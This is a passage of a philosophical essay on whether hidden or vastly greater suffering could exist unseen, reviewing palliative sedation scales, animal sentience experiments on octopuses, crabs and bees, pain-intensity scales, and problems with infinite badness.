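When doctors cannot relieve a dying patient's distress in any other way, they may use palliative sedation, giving her drugs that lower her consciousness and sometimes keeping her sedated until she dies. A sedated patient who was still suffering would closely fit Turchin's description.

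Staff often use the Richmond Agitation-Sedation Scale, or a version of it for palliative care, to judge how deeply a patient is sedated. *How to measure the effects and potential adverse events of palliative sedation?*, a 2020 review, explains that scores run from +4 for a combative patient to −5 for one who cannot be roused. Staff assign the score without any report from the patient. Some teams instead use the Ramsay scale, which nobody had validated in palliative care. In *Continuous Sedation in Palliative Care in Portugal*, a study of patients admitted in 2022, nurses rated both consciousness and comfort.

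These scales measure whether a person responds to a voice or a touch. A patient who could hear and understand but could not move would score −5, the same as one who felt nothing. But sedated dying patients are not normally paralysed, so a relaxed face is better evidence of comfort in them than in a surgical patient given a muscle relaxant.

Some patients also wake up. *Monitoring the clinical practice of palliative sedation (PALSED)*, the plan for an international study of people with advanced cancer, includes regaining consciousness among the events that staff should record each day. Patients who wake could be asked how the last few hours had been, but one given midazolam, a common choice for palliative sedation, might sincerely answer that she had felt nothing, because the drug blocks memory. Surgical patients gave that answer the morning after they had squeezed a researcher's hand.

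*Comfort in palliative sedation (Compas)* is the plan for another study of whether sedated patients who cannot communicate are free of pain. The researchers intend to compare the usual observation scales and the family's impressions with an EEG-based monitor and the analgesia nociception index, a device that estimates pain from small variations in the heartbeat. They will consider a scale validated if it agrees with the monitors.

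That would be better than relying on a nurse's observation alone, and a disagreement could reveal patients whose distress had gone unnoticed. But agreement would be weaker evidence of comfort than it sounds. Monitor readings, too, are interpreted using what we know from people who could describe how they felt, and all four of Xu's patients had unusually little variation in their heartbeat even before the ventilator was removed. If a scale and a monitor both indicate comfort, the patient may be comfortable, or her body may no longer produce the signs they measure.

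## Animals that cannot say what they feel

Most dying patients could speak until recently, and newborns will learn to, but calves never speak. Researchers therefore can't check a sign of pain in a calf against the calf's own report. For animals, they have only behaviour and the nervous systems that produce it. Animals are also by far the largest group in Turchin's scenario.

### Detecting damage and feeling pain

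Nociception, the process by which the body signals damage, starts in nerve endings that respond only to strong stimuli, such as extreme heat or a harsh chemical. It can trigger a movement without any feeling. In *Sentience in Cephalopod Molluscs*, Schnell, Browning and colleagues describe an experiment in which severed octopus arms pulled away from forceps, fresh water and acid, but not from seawater or a gentle touch. Few people would say that the arms were in pain. So when an intact octopus jerks an arm away, we learn that octopuses have nociception, but not much about whether they feel pain.

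Schnell and colleagues therefore look for eight signs of sentience, the capacity for pleasant and unpleasant feelings. Four concern the nervous system. The animal has nociceptors, brain regions that combine information from several senses, and connections between the two, and painkillers or its own body chemistry change how it responds to harm. The other four concern behaviour. The animal weighs harm against reward, protects the injured part of its body, learns about harm in fairly sophisticated ways, and values a painkiller when injured. None proves sentience, but each makes it somewhat more likely.

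An animal that does not tend a wound may still feel pain. Cuttlefish brush their arms over a spot where acid has been injected under the skin, but injured squid do not tend their wounds. However, an injury makes nerves more sensitive even on the other side of a squid's body, so the whole animal may be on alert without knowing where the wound is.

Painkillers raise a similar problem. For *Effects of Acetic Acid and Morphine in Shore Crabs, Carcinus maenas*, Barr and Elwood (2024) injected acid into one leg of each crab. The crabs rubbed the leg and held it off the floor, and some shed it. Morphine changed their behaviour in other ways but did not reduce these responses. Perhaps the rubbing has nothing to do with pain, or perhaps, as Barr and Elwood conclude, morphine doesn't relieve pain in crabs. A doctor would settle this with a human patient by asking whether the drug had helped.

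Learned preferences avoid part of this difficulty because they show what an animal chooses once the injury is over. *Artificial Intelligence and Metazoan Nervous Systems* (Sinmez, van den Hoven and colleagues, 2026), a review of how far biology can support claims about animal suffering, discusses a study of calves whose horn buds had been removed. The calves associated one pen with the operation under local anaesthetic, and another with the same operation plus a second painkiller. They spent more time in the second pen and lay down there more often when the added drug was meloxicam, but spent less time there when it was ketoprofen. The researchers suggested that the ketoprofen had worn off while the calves were still in the pen, so their pain was rising by the end, but they did not test this.

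### Octopuses, acid and a local anaesthetic

Robyn Crook used the same kind of test on octopuses in a study published in 2021. It went roughly as follows:

1. An octopus explores a tank with spots on the walls at one end and stripes at the other. The researcher notes which end it prefers.
2. The next day, the octopus receives an injection of dilute acetic acid, the acid in vinegar, in one arm. It then spends 20 minutes shut in the end it prefers.
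3. In another version, an octopus that has had the acid receives lidocaine, a local anaesthetic, and then spends 20 minutes shut in the end it likes less.
4. Some hours later, the octopus can go wherever it wants.

Other octopuses received salt water instead of acid. The experiment used four groups of seven or eight animals. Octopuses given acid later avoided the end they had originally preferred, while those given only salt water did not change their preference. Octopuses given acid and then lidocaine came to prefer the end where the lidocaine had taken effect. Those given lidocaine without acid developed no such preference, so they don't seem to enjoy the drug itself. The acid also made the octopuses groom the injected spot with their beaks, and lidocaine stopped this.

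A reflex in the arm can't explain the result. A severed arm can pull away from acid, but it can't remember hours later that the acid came with spots on the wall. The octopus must have used its brain to link the place with what happened there.

The experiment does not quite show that the octopuses valued relief. Schnell and colleagues point out that it had no group of octopuses that received acid and then salt water before going into the less preferred end. Those octopuses might also have come to prefer that end, simply because the acid had been worst in the other one. Lidocaine also works on the nerves in the arm, so even with the missing group, a preference for lidocaine would show only that an octopus wants the damage signals to stop. A preference for a drug that acted on the brain would be better evidence that the octopus wants a feeling to stop.

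The octopus's brain might still mark a place as one to avoid and steer the animal away from it without the animal feeling any pain. Crook also removed the brain and recorded from the nerves that run towards it from the arms. These nerves kept firing for more than 30 minutes after the acid injection, and lidocaine stopped the firing. Sinmez and colleagues note that these recordings show a lasting damage signal but can't show how an octopus interprets it.

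### Hermit crabs that give up their shells

A hermit crab lives in an empty snail shell and almost never leaves it without another to move into. For *Pain experience in hermit crabs?* (2009), Elwood and Appel gave crabs small electric shocks inside their shells. They proposed that we may infer pain when an animal weighs its response to harm against other needs, remembers the experience and avoids the situation in future.

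*Gender differences, responsiveness and memory of a potentially painful event* (Appel and Elwood, 2009) reports that shocked crabs often left their shells. Some groomed their abdomens, and most eventually went back. The researchers offered them a new shell 20 seconds later. Shocked crabs were more willing than others to investigate and choose new shells. *When and why are motivational trade-offs evidence of sentience?* (Brown and Birch, 2025) reports that this effect lasted for 24 hours.

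In a companion experiment, the researchers repeated the shock every two seconds and raised the voltage each time until the crab came out. *Changing priorities about protective shelters*, a review of such tests, reports that crabs left shells of a preferred species at an average of 17.7 volts and shells of a less preferred species at 14.99 volts.

A simple reflex would presumably have driven the crabs out at the same voltage whichever shell they were in. The shells may conduct electricity differently, so the crabs may not have received the same shock, but a later experiment makes this less likely to be the full explanation. In *Trade-offs between predator avoidance and electric shock avoidance in hermit crabs* (Magee and Elwood, 2016), it took a higher voltage to make a crab leave its shell when the water smelled of a predator, and a smell should not affect how well a shell conducts.

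The crab's nervous system therefore combines information about the shock with information about the shell and its surroundings. But two signals can both affect how an animal moves without the animal feeling either of them. In a more recent study of shore crabs, *Trade-Offs between Avoidance of Noxious Electric Shock and Avoidance of Bright Light*, Barr and Elwood (2024) report that crabs shocked in a dark shelter were less likely to use it again if the light outside was dim and the shock had been strong. That is a sensible decision, but a simple machine could make it too, so it doesn't show that the crabs felt the shock.

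### Bumblebees, heat and sugar

Gibbons, Versace and colleagues (2022), in *Motivational trade-offs and modulation of nociception in bumblebees*, tested whether bees would put up with heat for better food. They let 41 bees, one at a time, choose among four feeders. Two always held a 40 per cent sugar solution. The other two held 10, 20, 30 or 40 per cent, depending on the bee's group, and a different colour marked each pair. Each bee first fed with all the feeders at room temperature. The researchers then heated the two feeders that always held 40 per cent to 55 °C.

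When all four feeders held equally good food, bees took 50 per cent of their meals from the first pair before it was heated and 30 per cent afterwards. They were more willing to use the hot feeders when the cooler ones held weaker solutions. Bees would use the sweeter feeders more when the alternative was poor even without heat, but the quality of the alternative made a bigger difference when the sweeter feeders were hot. If heat did not change how much the alternative mattered, a difference at least that large would turn up about one time in 25, so the evidence is decent but not overwhelming.

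The bees also seemed to decide from memory. On their first trip, they landed on a feeder without feeding 2.45 times on average. By the last trip this had fallen to 1.09, which suggests that they had learned what each colour and position meant. In a follow-up that Brown and Birch describe, which tested only ten bees, the feeders were empty and the bees still landed on them in the same pattern.

A bee that chooses a feeder before landing has not yet tasted the sugar or felt the heat, so its brain must be using what it learned earlier. This rules out an explanation that the crab experiments leave open, in which the animal just responds to the stronger of two sensations. But the bee could have learned unconsciously. Each meal might strengthen or weaken its tendency to land on a colour, as a reward signal does in a computer program that learns by trial and error, without any pain or pleasure.

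Gibbons and colleagues say that their result is consistent with pain but is not a formal proof. Other kinds of evidence have since appeared. *In search of evidence for the experience of pain in honeybees* had noted in 2017 that nobody had reported bees grooming an injured part of the body for long periods, but Gibbons, Pasquini and colleagues later reported self-protective behaviour in bumblebees (*Noxious stimulation induces self-protective behavior in bumblebees*, 2024).

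### A worm that passes the test

The nematode worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which has 302 neurons, also makes trade-offs. It is more likely to cross a harmful barrier of copper or fructose to reach a smell that usually means food when the smell is strong and the barrier is weak. A hungry worm takes more risks than a well-fed one.

Brown and Birch explain that the worm sometimes does this with two sensory neurons that send signals to a third. One signal promotes going forward, the other promotes turning back, and the worm follows the stronger one. Nothing in the process seems to represent food or danger as such. This shows that an animal can appear to weigh pain against food when a few cells are adding and subtracting, though it doesn't prove that the worm feels nothing.

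Brown and Birch conclude that trade-offs are evidence of feeling only when the right kind of mechanism produces them. The crab compares shells by size, weight, fit and colour, using sight, touch and memory, and the bee remembers what it found at a particular place. Unlike the worm, both apparently represent things in the world. That makes feeling more likely in crabs and bees, though Brown and Birch admit that human brains also combine much information unconsciously.

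Björn Brembs, a neurogeneticist, is more pessimistic. He says a single inhibitory synapse explains the worm's trade-off, and that something similar happens in courting fruit flies. As courtship goes on, dopamine increasingly suppresses the neurons that detect threats, so a fly that stays despite danger isn't weighing danger against mating. Brembs expects biologists to find more such cases, and each one would rule out another behaviour as a sign of sentience.

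His examples are a good reason to distrust the word "trade-off" until somebody has looked at the circuit. But finding a circuit can't by itself show that an animal feels nothing. Human decisions also depend on synapses, and people would still feel pain if neuroscientists traced all of those synapses.

Another objection is that pain may make trade-offs harder, because it takes up attention and people in pain do worse at tasks that require concentration. A bee that compares feeders efficiently may therefore not be in much pain. Brown and Birch reply that feelings may push an animal towards a quick decision even if they interfere with careful deliberation. They also point out that nobody seems to have tested whether people can make trade-offs just as well without conscious feeling. Such a test would help a great deal, because people can say which of their feelings were conscious.

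### Thinking about one's own pain

Some philosophers think that no behaviour of this kind could show conscious pain. They hold higher-order theories, on which a pain is conscious only if the creature in pain thinks, or could readily think, that it is in pain. Peter Carruthers defended a view like this in *Brute Experience* (1989). He gave the example of a driver who steers around a parked lorry while thinking about something else. The driver must have seen the lorry, but he wasn't conscious of seeing it. If animals can't think about their own experiences, all their pains might be unconscious in the same way.

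The example is less persuasive for pain than for vision. The driver doesn't notice the lorry because his attention is elsewhere, but a burn would get his attention whether or not he reflected on it. His experience of the lorry may lack attention or a connection to memory, and animals have both. Sinmez and colleagues also leave open the possibility that an animal feels an unpleasant state without reflecting on it.

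Other higher-order theorists, such as David Rosenthal, think the necessary thoughts can be simple enough for many animals to have. If they are right, the theory doesn't rule out conscious pain in calves. The demanding version also has the awkward consequence of ruling it out in newborn babies.

### Missing brain structures

A more biological objection is that animals such as fish and octopuses lack the parts of the brain that produce pain in people. The neuroscientist Brian Key argued in *Why Fish Do Not Feel Pain* (2016) that human pain depends on the neocortex, the layered outer part of the brain that only mammals have. If pain requires a neocortex, Crook's octopuses were not in pain, however they behaved.

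That inference is reasonable if nothing else can do the neocortex's job, but birds suggest that something else can. Sinmez and colleagues report that pigeons and barn owls have repeated, column-like circuits in the outer part of the forebrain, with connections running in both directions, even though the tissue is not layered like a mammal's. Similar wiring doesn't prove similar feeling, but it does show that comparable circuits can evolve in a different shape, so a missing structure is weaker evidence than a missing function.

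The function is hard to locate in an octopus. *Designing Brains for Pain* describes experiments in which octopuses learned to reject an object because they got an electric shock when they touched it. After surgeons removed the upper part of the brain, the octopuses kept accepting the object despite the shocks. This fits the idea that pain arises in the removed part. It fits equally well with the idea that octopuses use that part to learn, and that without it they still feel pain but can't connect it with the object.

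### Acting before anyone knows

Jonathan Birch, a philosopher who led a review of the evidence for the British government, thinks we shouldn't wait for this dispute to end. He told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that we need ways of managing the uncertainty "rather than pretending that we're able to resolve it". Under his precautionary principle, uncertainty about whether animals are sentient is no reason to postpone cost-effective protection when they face serious harm to their welfare.

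In *The Edge of Sentience* (2024), Birch argues that precautions are warranted when evidence makes sentience a realistic possibility that it would be irresponsible to ignore. A bare possibility is not enough, and the precautions should be in proportion to the risk. Killing lobsters more quickly, for example, is a small burden compared with the harm boiling would do them if they can suffer.

The government review, *Review of the evidence of sentience in cephalopod molluscs and decapod crustaceans* (Birch, Browning and colleagues, 2021), drew on more than 300 studies. The government then extended its animal sentience bill to octopuses, crabs and their relatives. According to *Defending and refining the Birch et al. (2021) precautionary framework* (Fischer, Gottlieb and colleagues, 2025), a common rule of thumb is that welfare law should treat animals as sentient if they meet at least five of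 the eight criteria.

*Sentience in cephalopod molluscs* (2026), the published version of the review by Schnell and colleagues, gives the latest scores for cephalopods. The researchers have high or very high confidence that octopuses and cuttlefish meet six of the eight criteria, squid five, and the nautilus one, mainly because hardly anyone has studied the nautilus. They were not confident that any of these animals failed a criterion. Low scores reflect missing evidence, so the nautilus's score does not mean it has a one-in-eight chance of being sentient.

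Lawmakers usually protect whole classes of animals, so experiments on octopuses can also lead to protection for nautiluses. Someone could reasonably object that this stretches the evidence, or ask why the line should fall at five criteria and not four or seven. Birch would accept that the line is a practical one. But refusing to draw a line is also a choice, and it harms crabs if they do suffer.

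Many scientists now accept the general approach. According to the New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness (2024), there is strong scientific support for conscious experience in mammals and birds, and at least a realistic possibility of it in all vertebrates and many invertebrates, including insects. Birch (2025), in *Why is animal consciousness controversial?*, takes the declaration as a sign that scientific opinion is moving towards what most pet owners already believed. However, the declaration is evidence of what researchers think, and they rely on experiments like the ones on bees and crabs.

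### When there may be nothing to know

Birch's argument assumes that we might be wrong about whether a crab is conscious. Carruthers, who has changed his mind about animals, argues in *Human and Animal Minds* (2019) that for many animals there is no fact of the matter about whether they are conscious, and so nothing for us to be wrong about.

Carruthers starts from the human case. Each of us understands consciousness by attending to a state of our own, such as a toothache, and thinking that this is what it is like. The human states we can pick out this way are those the brain broadcasts widely, so that memory, planning and speech can all use them. Carruthers thinks consciousness consists in this broadcasting and involves no further private quality. A bee's brain presumably also shares information among several systems, but fewer of them, and in a different arrangement. If consciousness were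 a further quality, the bee would either have it or lack it. Without such a quality, once we know everything about how the bee's brain shares information, no further fact could settle whether this sharing is similar enough to ours to count as consciousness. He also does not think the bee could be slightly conscious, since he holds that consciousness does not come in degrees.

Biologists who disagree about whether viruses are alive are in a similar position. They may know exactly what a virus does and still disagree, because they lack a rule for applying the word "alive", and no experiment would supply one.

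Suppose that the only candidates for hidden agony in a hellworld are crabs, and that there is no fact about whether crabs are conscious. Then there is no hidden fact about whether they suffer. A trustworthy AI could describe every connection in a crab's nervous system and everything the crab tries to avoid, and it would have left nothing out. It couldn't tell us whether the crab was really suffering, because that question would have no answer.

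Such a world would not be a counterexample to the claim that an honest account can exhibit any hellworld, because it would not definitely be a hellworld. But we couldn't conclude from the AI's silence that all was well there either, because "the crabs are not suffering" would be no more true than "the crabs are suffering".

The crabs would also still want to escape the shock. Carruthers thinks we can care about an animal's pains and frustrated desires without first deciding whether they are conscious, and researchers can discover facts about those pains and desires. An AI would have more to report under an illusionist view like Frankish's, which counts an animal's reactions as pain.

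Whether Carruthers is right depends partly on how closely the signs of sentience go together across species, which nobody yet knows. Brown and Birch hope that consciousness will prove to be a natural kind, a category with a real boundary in nature, like polio. If the signs tend to occur together and one mechanism explains why, researchers could check whether a bee has that mechanism. Carruthers's view will look better if the signs are scattered, with trade-offs in one animal and wound-tending in another.

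Even if he is right about bees, his argument is harder to apply to calves. A calf's brain has a neocortex and is organised far more like ours than a bee's is, so there is less reason to say that our concepts leave the case unsettled. If there is a fact about whether a calf can suffer, the evidence suggests that it can.

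## Pain far worse than behaviour suggests

In Turchin's world, the same beings feel pain as in ours, but it hurts more. Earlier in the thread under Armstrong's post, Turchin had asked whether pain has a maximum. He reasoned that if it does, an evil AI building a hell would have to attack many of our values at once. If it doesn't, the AI could keep upgrading human brains to feel more pain, which he found more disturbing. That hell requires altered brains, but the ordinary-looking world he described later may not.

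### The worst pain people report

Cluster headache may be close to the most pain a human can feel. The attacks affect one side of the face, last from 15 minutes to three hours and can occur eight times a day, according to a review in the BMJ by Burish and a colleague. In *Cluster headache is one of the most intensely painful human conditions* (2021), 1,604 patients rated their attacks from 0 to 10. The average was 9.7, and 72 per cent chose 10. Patients who had also experienced labour or kidney stones rated those at 7.2 and 6.9 on average. UTHealth Houston's *Advances in the Diagnosis & Management of Cluster Headache* reports that 55 to 64 per cent of patients have suicidal thoughts.

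This was an internet survey, so people with severe attacks may have been more likely to answer. But the same people rated both kinds of pain, which makes the comparison more informative than if different people had rated each.

Patients who rated their attacks 10 were no more likely to be restless than those who gave lower ratings. They more often sweated (60 per cent against 49) and had a red or watering eye (91 per cent against 85). The lack of a difference in restlessness slightly resembles Turchin's world, but the difference in pain still showed in patients' bodies and in what they said. Restlessness is also typical of the condition, so there may have been little room for it to increase.

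### Are pain scales logarithmic?

A patient who has already reported 10 on a 10-point pain scale can't report anything worse. In *Logarithmic Scales of Pleasure and Pain*, Gómez-Emilsson (2019) argued that the usual scale squeezes an enormous range of pain into a few numbers. He started from Weber's law, under which we notice a change only if it is a large enough proportion of what was there before. Someone who can't tell 100 grams from 105 can't tell 200 from 210 either. This could be because the senses compress strong signals before we feel them, or because we feel the full increase but become worse at noticing differences as the feeling grows. Gómez-Emilsson thinks the second explanation is true of pain, and that each extra point on the scale therefore multiplies the pain instead of adding a fixed amount.

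Some people who devised pain scales agree. Justin Schmidt, an entomologist who was stung by more than 80 species of insect, said each level on his four-point scale is ten times as painful as the one below, so the worst stings would be a thousand times as painful as the mildest. On the KIP scale for cluster headaches, a 10 is supposed to be ten times as intense as a 5. If every step multiplies the pain equally, a KIP 10 is only about 63 times as intense as a KIP 1. Insect stings are unlikely to cover a much wider range of pain than cluster headaches, so these multipliers are probably rough impressions.

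Gómez-Emilsson also surveyed 97 people about the worst experiences of their lives. *The heavy-tailed valence hypothesis* (2023) reanalysed the answers. Half of the respondents said their worst pain was at least twice as bad as their second worst. If other pains are spaced like this, the worst could easily be a hundred times as intense as the mildest, since seven doublings make a factor of 128. When asked directly, about 86 per cent gave a larger ratio than their own 0-to-10 ratings implied. The paper suggests that people use the scale evenly up to about 8 or 9 and then compress everything worse into what is left.

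This evidence is weak. Gómez-Emilsson admits that the survey lacked rigour, and it didn't specify whether people should compare minutes or months, or physical or emotional pain. The most common answer was a father's death, and somebody who calls such a death ten times worse than a broken arm may be describing how much it mattered rather than how painful it was. The gap between a person's two worst experiences is also likely to be unusually large, so it is a poor guide to the gaps between milder ones.

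Junge and Reisenzein (2016) note that ratings of emotion may be only ordinal, meaning that they put feelings in order without showing how far apart they are. Comparing ratings between people is harder still. Association for Psychological Science's *Measuring Pain With a Flash* gives the example of a patient with fibromyalgia, a chronic pain condition, and a child with a skinned knee who both rate their pain 7. When they have to compare their pain with a bright light, the patient might stay at 7 while the child drops to 3.

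Decision theory gives "ten times as bad" a clearer meaning. Pain A is ten times as bad as pain B for a person if she would be indifferent between B for certain and a one-in-ten chance of A. But nobody can offer a newborn this choice, and two people who make identical choices might still differ in how much everything hurts.

Human pain probably covers a wider range than a 0-to-10 scale suggests. But the evidence for this comes from people who noticed and reported that one pain was far worse than another, whereas Turchin's sufferers give no hint of such a difference.

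### Pain that destroys speech

In *The Body in Pain* (1985), the literary scholar Elaine Scarry argued that severe physical pain "actively destroys" language, reducing a person to the cries people make before they learn to speak. Part of her explanation is that pain, unlike most states of mind, isn't about anything. When we fear a dog or long for a friend, we can point to the dog or the friend, but a person in pain has nothing outside the body to point to.

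Accounts of extreme pain partly support her. Gómez-Emilsson quotes a man who let a tarantula hawk, a large wasp, sting him on camera. The man fell down screaming and found it very hard to describe what was happening because his mind had gone to a "blank emptiness". A writer in Southwest Contemporary remembers their thoughts during severe pain as raw, alert and "unconditioned by concepts", until opiates took the distress away.

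Yet both of them found words later. So did the psychologist Dr Schor, who has had cluster headaches since he was 21 and told The Hospitalist that they don't ache but have a piercing intensity. Some people can even speak while the pain lasts. Reducing Suffering, a website by Brian Tomasik, describes a researcher stung by an Irukandji jellyfish who said, even after the maximum dose of morphine, that she wished she could rip her skin off. Another victim said the pain starts at the level of the worst moment of a labour contraction and builds from there. Scarry wouldn't be surprised, since much of her book is about how doctors, lawyers and former prisoners find language for pain.

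These witnesses are a biased sample, because anyone whose pain also erased her memory could not report it later. But other people would probably notice if a healthy woman stopped speaking in the middle of dinner and later remembered nothing, and she would soon see a neurologist. For Turchin's world to look ordinary, such episodes must happen mainly when nobody expects the person to speak, such as when she is dying.

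### William James on why pain hurts

William James gave an evolutionary reason to expect feelings and behaviour to match. In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), he attacked the view that feelings are by-products of the brain with no effects. He noted that burns, wounds and suffocation generally feel bad, while eating when hungry and resting when tired feel good. If feelings affect behaviour, natural selection can explain this, because an animal that enjoyed suffocating would put its head under water and die within minutes. If feelings have no effects, it is a mystery why burning doesn't feel delightful and breathing doesn't feel like agony.

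Natural selection is a reason to doubt that animals feel agony that serves no purpose. In *Suffering*, Metzinger (2016) describes pain as partly a loss of control over attention, which becomes fixed on the part that hurts. A calf whose sore hoof felt like a cluster headache would presumably stop grazing and fail to notice a wolf. Calves with milder pain would survive more often, and over many generations the agony would disappear.

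This assumes that a large increase in pain would change what the calf does. A commenter on *Might intense agony be widespread*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggested why it might not. Suppose an animal chooses the action with the highest expected value:

> EV(action) = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + …

Each *v* is how good or bad a possible outcome would feel, and each *p* is its probability. If we multiply every *v* by the same positive number *k*, each action's total is also multiplied by *k*, so the same action is still best. The commenter used this to argue that animals might feel almost nothing and behave exactly as they do. The argument works equally well if *k* is a billion, so their pain could also be far worse than their behaviour suggests.

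But for behaviour to stay the same, *k* has to multiply pleasures too. Suppose a hen would get 5 units of pleasure from some grain and 3 units of pain from walking to it on a bad leg. She goes, because the total is +2. If we multiply only the pain by ten, the total is 5 − 30 = −25, and she stays. If we multiply both, it is 50 − 30 = +20, and she still goes. So a world where only pain is vastly greater would look different from ours, unless animals' choices no longer depended on how much things hurt.

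A world where every feeling is more intense could look the same as ours, but it need not be a hellworld. It is far better than ours if its pleasures outweigh its pains, and far worse if its animals' pains outweigh their pleasures, as some people believe is already true of wild animals. Turchin's world is therefore easier to defend if he gives up the idea that only suffering has increased.

Even then, real brains may not allow such scaling. More intense feelings might take more energy or more of the nervous system, and selection would favour brains that made the same choices using less of either. *The heavy-tailed valence hypothesis* replies to this objection that an animal may need a large reserve capacity for feeling, in case many threats occur at once. That could explain a range wider than everyday life requires, but hardly one billions of times wider.

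James's argument is weakest at death. Whatever a gazelle feels while lions are eating it, it will have no more young, so making its last minute gentler would not help a gene spread. The same is true of many painful diseases of old age. The gazelle also has no useful choice left to make, so extra pain wouldn't make its decisions worse. James admitted many exceptions to his rule. He thought they involved experiences that were not vital or not universal, but death is universal.

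That gives us some reason to fear that dying hurts more than it needs to. It doesn't suggest pain beyond anything else in an animal's life, because the gazelle dies with the same nervous system that dealt with its earlier injuries. Some deaths may even hurt less than they appear to. The missionary David Livingstone remembered a dreamy state without pain or terror when a lion seized and shook him. But he survived, so we can't be sure that animals that are killed feel the same.

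Metzinger suspects that creatures have also evolved not to notice some of their own bad feelings, since a person who noticed how many of her moments were unpleasant might lose the will to carry on. He and his colleagues sent students ten phone signals a day for a week and asked whether they would choose to relive the moment just before each one. The students said yes for about 31 per cent of the moments. Many were surprised, and began to explain why the result didn't matter. Metzinger doesn't claim that such a small pilot study proves anything, and a moment not worth reliving may just be dull. The study does suggest that people who describe their lives as happy may have overlooked a good deal of mild unpleasantness, but not that they could overlook agony.

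### Psychophysical harmony

Philosophers have recently revived James's puzzle as the problem of psychophysical harmony. In *Psychophysical Harmony*, Brian Cutter and Dustin Crummett use the term for the fortunate match between experiences and the physical states that accompany them. Pain goes with avoidance, which is a reasonable response to it, and people who say they are in pain usually are. But it seems that under different laws of nature, people might flee fires while feeling bliss.

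Cutter and Crummett don't think natural selection explains why feelings match behaviour. It favours brains that make animals avoid fire, whatever the animals feel. Even if feelings affect behaviour, the laws of nature could have made bliss cause avoidance, and selection would then have produced animals that feel bliss when they burn. They conclude that the match would be a remarkable coincidence unless something explains it, and they take it as evidence for God.

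Others think the match between how pain feels and what it makes animals do is no coincidence. Functionalists hold that a state that makes animals flee and then guard the wound could not be bliss. Hedda Hassel Mørch, in *The Evolutionary Argument for Phenomenal Powers*, still treats pain as a real felt quality, but proposes that pain by its nature makes a creature try to avoid it. If she is right, a much greater pain brings a much stronger push to escape, and a calf in hidden agony would need something equally strong to hold it back.

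If Cutter and Crummett are right, worlds with mismatched feelings are possible, and there may be a great many of them. Each of us can tell that our own feelings match our behaviour fairly well, and the simplest assumption is that the same laws hold for calves. But this harmony mostly concerns whether a feeling is good or bad, and which feelings are worse than others. A calf whose pains and pleasures were all a thousand times stronger than we suppose would still avoid what hurts and prefer the lesser pain, so its feelings and behaviour would be in perfect harmony. An adult human with feelings that much stronger would be different, because she would wrongly describe her agony as a slight headache.

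### Comparing pain across species

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, has tried to estimate how intensely different animals can feel. Its team, led by the philosopher Bob Fischer, estimated each animal's "welfare range", the distance between the best and worst states it can be in, as a fraction of the human range. The researchers searched the scientific literature for traits that might indicate stronger feelings, such as anxiety-like behaviour or certain kinds of learning. They then used several models to turn the results into numbers, and adjusted for the chance that the animal isn't sentient. Their median estimates, published in 2023, were about a third of the human range for chickens and 3 per cent for shrimp.

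The answer depends heavily on the model. A commenter on *Might intense agony be widespread* lists three figures for shrimp from Fischer's later book, the highest more than a thousand times the lowest. A model that gives all sentient animals the same range puts shrimp at 40 per cent, a figure presumably lowered by doubt about whether they are sentient. One that adds up behavioural and other traits gives 6.6 per cent, and one based on neurophysiology gives 0.035 per cent.

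The commenter also asks why the book doesn't consider more extreme models. Shrimp have about a millionth as many neurons as people, so if intensity rose with the square of the number of neurons, a shrimp's worst pain would be a trillionth of ours. This model could fit the observation that people with fewer neurons don't seem to feel much less pain. Estimates of the human total run only from 61 to 99 billion, so squaring gives a difference of about 2.6 times, which could easily go unnoticed.

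The essay defends the opposite possibility, that even shrimp and insects feel intense pain. Lobsters struggle in boiling water, much as we would. The biologist Richard Dawkins has suggested that a simple animal might need more pain than we do to learn the same lesson. Pain might also leave room for nothing else in a small mind, as torture does in ours.

Another commenter replied that a violent reaction doesn't require intense pain, because an animal might just have a low threshold for reacting to mild pain. Feelings help an animal decide which need comes first, and an animal with few needs can manage with a coarse scale of feeling. The number of pain levels an animal can tell apart also doesn't determine how bad the worst one is. A nervous system could have only two settings, "nothing" and "agony", or a thousand settings that are all mild.

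Both sides are guessing about how brains produce intensity. We could use the energy a shrimp's nervous system consumes to estimate its pain only if we knew how much pain a given amount of activity produces, and what researchers know about that comes from people and other vertebrates. *The intersection of moral weights and logarithmic pain* adds that people estimating welfare ranges may be judging how strong a sensation is when they mean to judge how unpleasant it is. If unpleasantness rises faster than strength, their comparisons could be badly wrong.

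None of this supports Turchin's idea that animals feel far more than people do. But even if he were right, it would be hard to tell from these estimates, because they are based on traits we can observe, and those traits are the same in the world he imagines as in ours.

### What "infinitely worse" would mean

People often say "infinitely worse", as Turchin did, about something very bad. Taken literally, it means that no chance of the greater pain, however small, is worth taking to avoid the lesser pain, and that no amount of the lesser pain is as bad as a moment of the greater.

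Few people treat any real pain this way. Somebody who drives to a pharmacy for headache tablets accepts a tiny risk of burning to death in a crash. Tomasik, who thinks extreme pain can make everything else seem trivial, would choose months or years of depression over one minute of burning at the stake. Someone who would accept at most a year of depression to avoid that minute treats the burning as about 525,600 times as bad per minute, which is a huge but finite ratio.

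It is also hard to see how a brain could produce infinite pain. *The heavy-tailed valence hypothesis* describes an imaginary test in which someone's pain repeatedly increases by the smallest amount she can notice, until she passes out or can't notice any further change. A finite brain would presumably allow only a finite number of steps. Gómez-Emilsson, who believes that very intense experiences exist, says that no experience is literally infinite, though some seem to be. One could still hold that a finite amount of pain is infinitely bad, but then, as with the step-by-step brain replacement, one small step would have to take the badness from finite to infinite.

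Infinite badness also makes ordinary reasoning about risk break down. Suppose there is a probability *p* that calves are in infinite agony, and that otherwise a farm has some finite value *v*. Its expected value is:

> p × (−∞) + (1 − p) × v = −∞

This holds whether *p* is one half or one in a trillion, so the slightest chance of infinite agony outweighs every finite benefit. But closing the farm might also lead to infinite agony in some unforeseen way. If the probability of that is above zero, closing the farm has an expected value of −∞ too, and the calculation can't rank the two options. If infinite bliss is possible as well, the total includes ∞ − ∞, which is undefined.

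One could instead choose the option that makes infinite agony least likely. This rule makes it possible to rank options again, but anyone who followed it strictly would sacrifice every finite good for a tiny reduction in the risk. It would be more reasonable to limit how much any one possibility can count, or to read "infinitely" as "enormously".

Large finite numbers can cause the same problem. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that a calf's pain is ten times what we think, a one-in-a-hundred chance that it is a hundred times, and so on. Each possibility adds the same amount to the expected pain, so the total grows without limit even though every possible pain is finite. If the probability instead falls a hundredfold each time the pain rises tenfold, the total levels off at a modest figure. The result depends heavily on how fast the probability falls, and we can't learn that rate from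 Turchin's story, because his world is meant to look the same however bad the pain is.

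## What an honest AI could tell us about such a world

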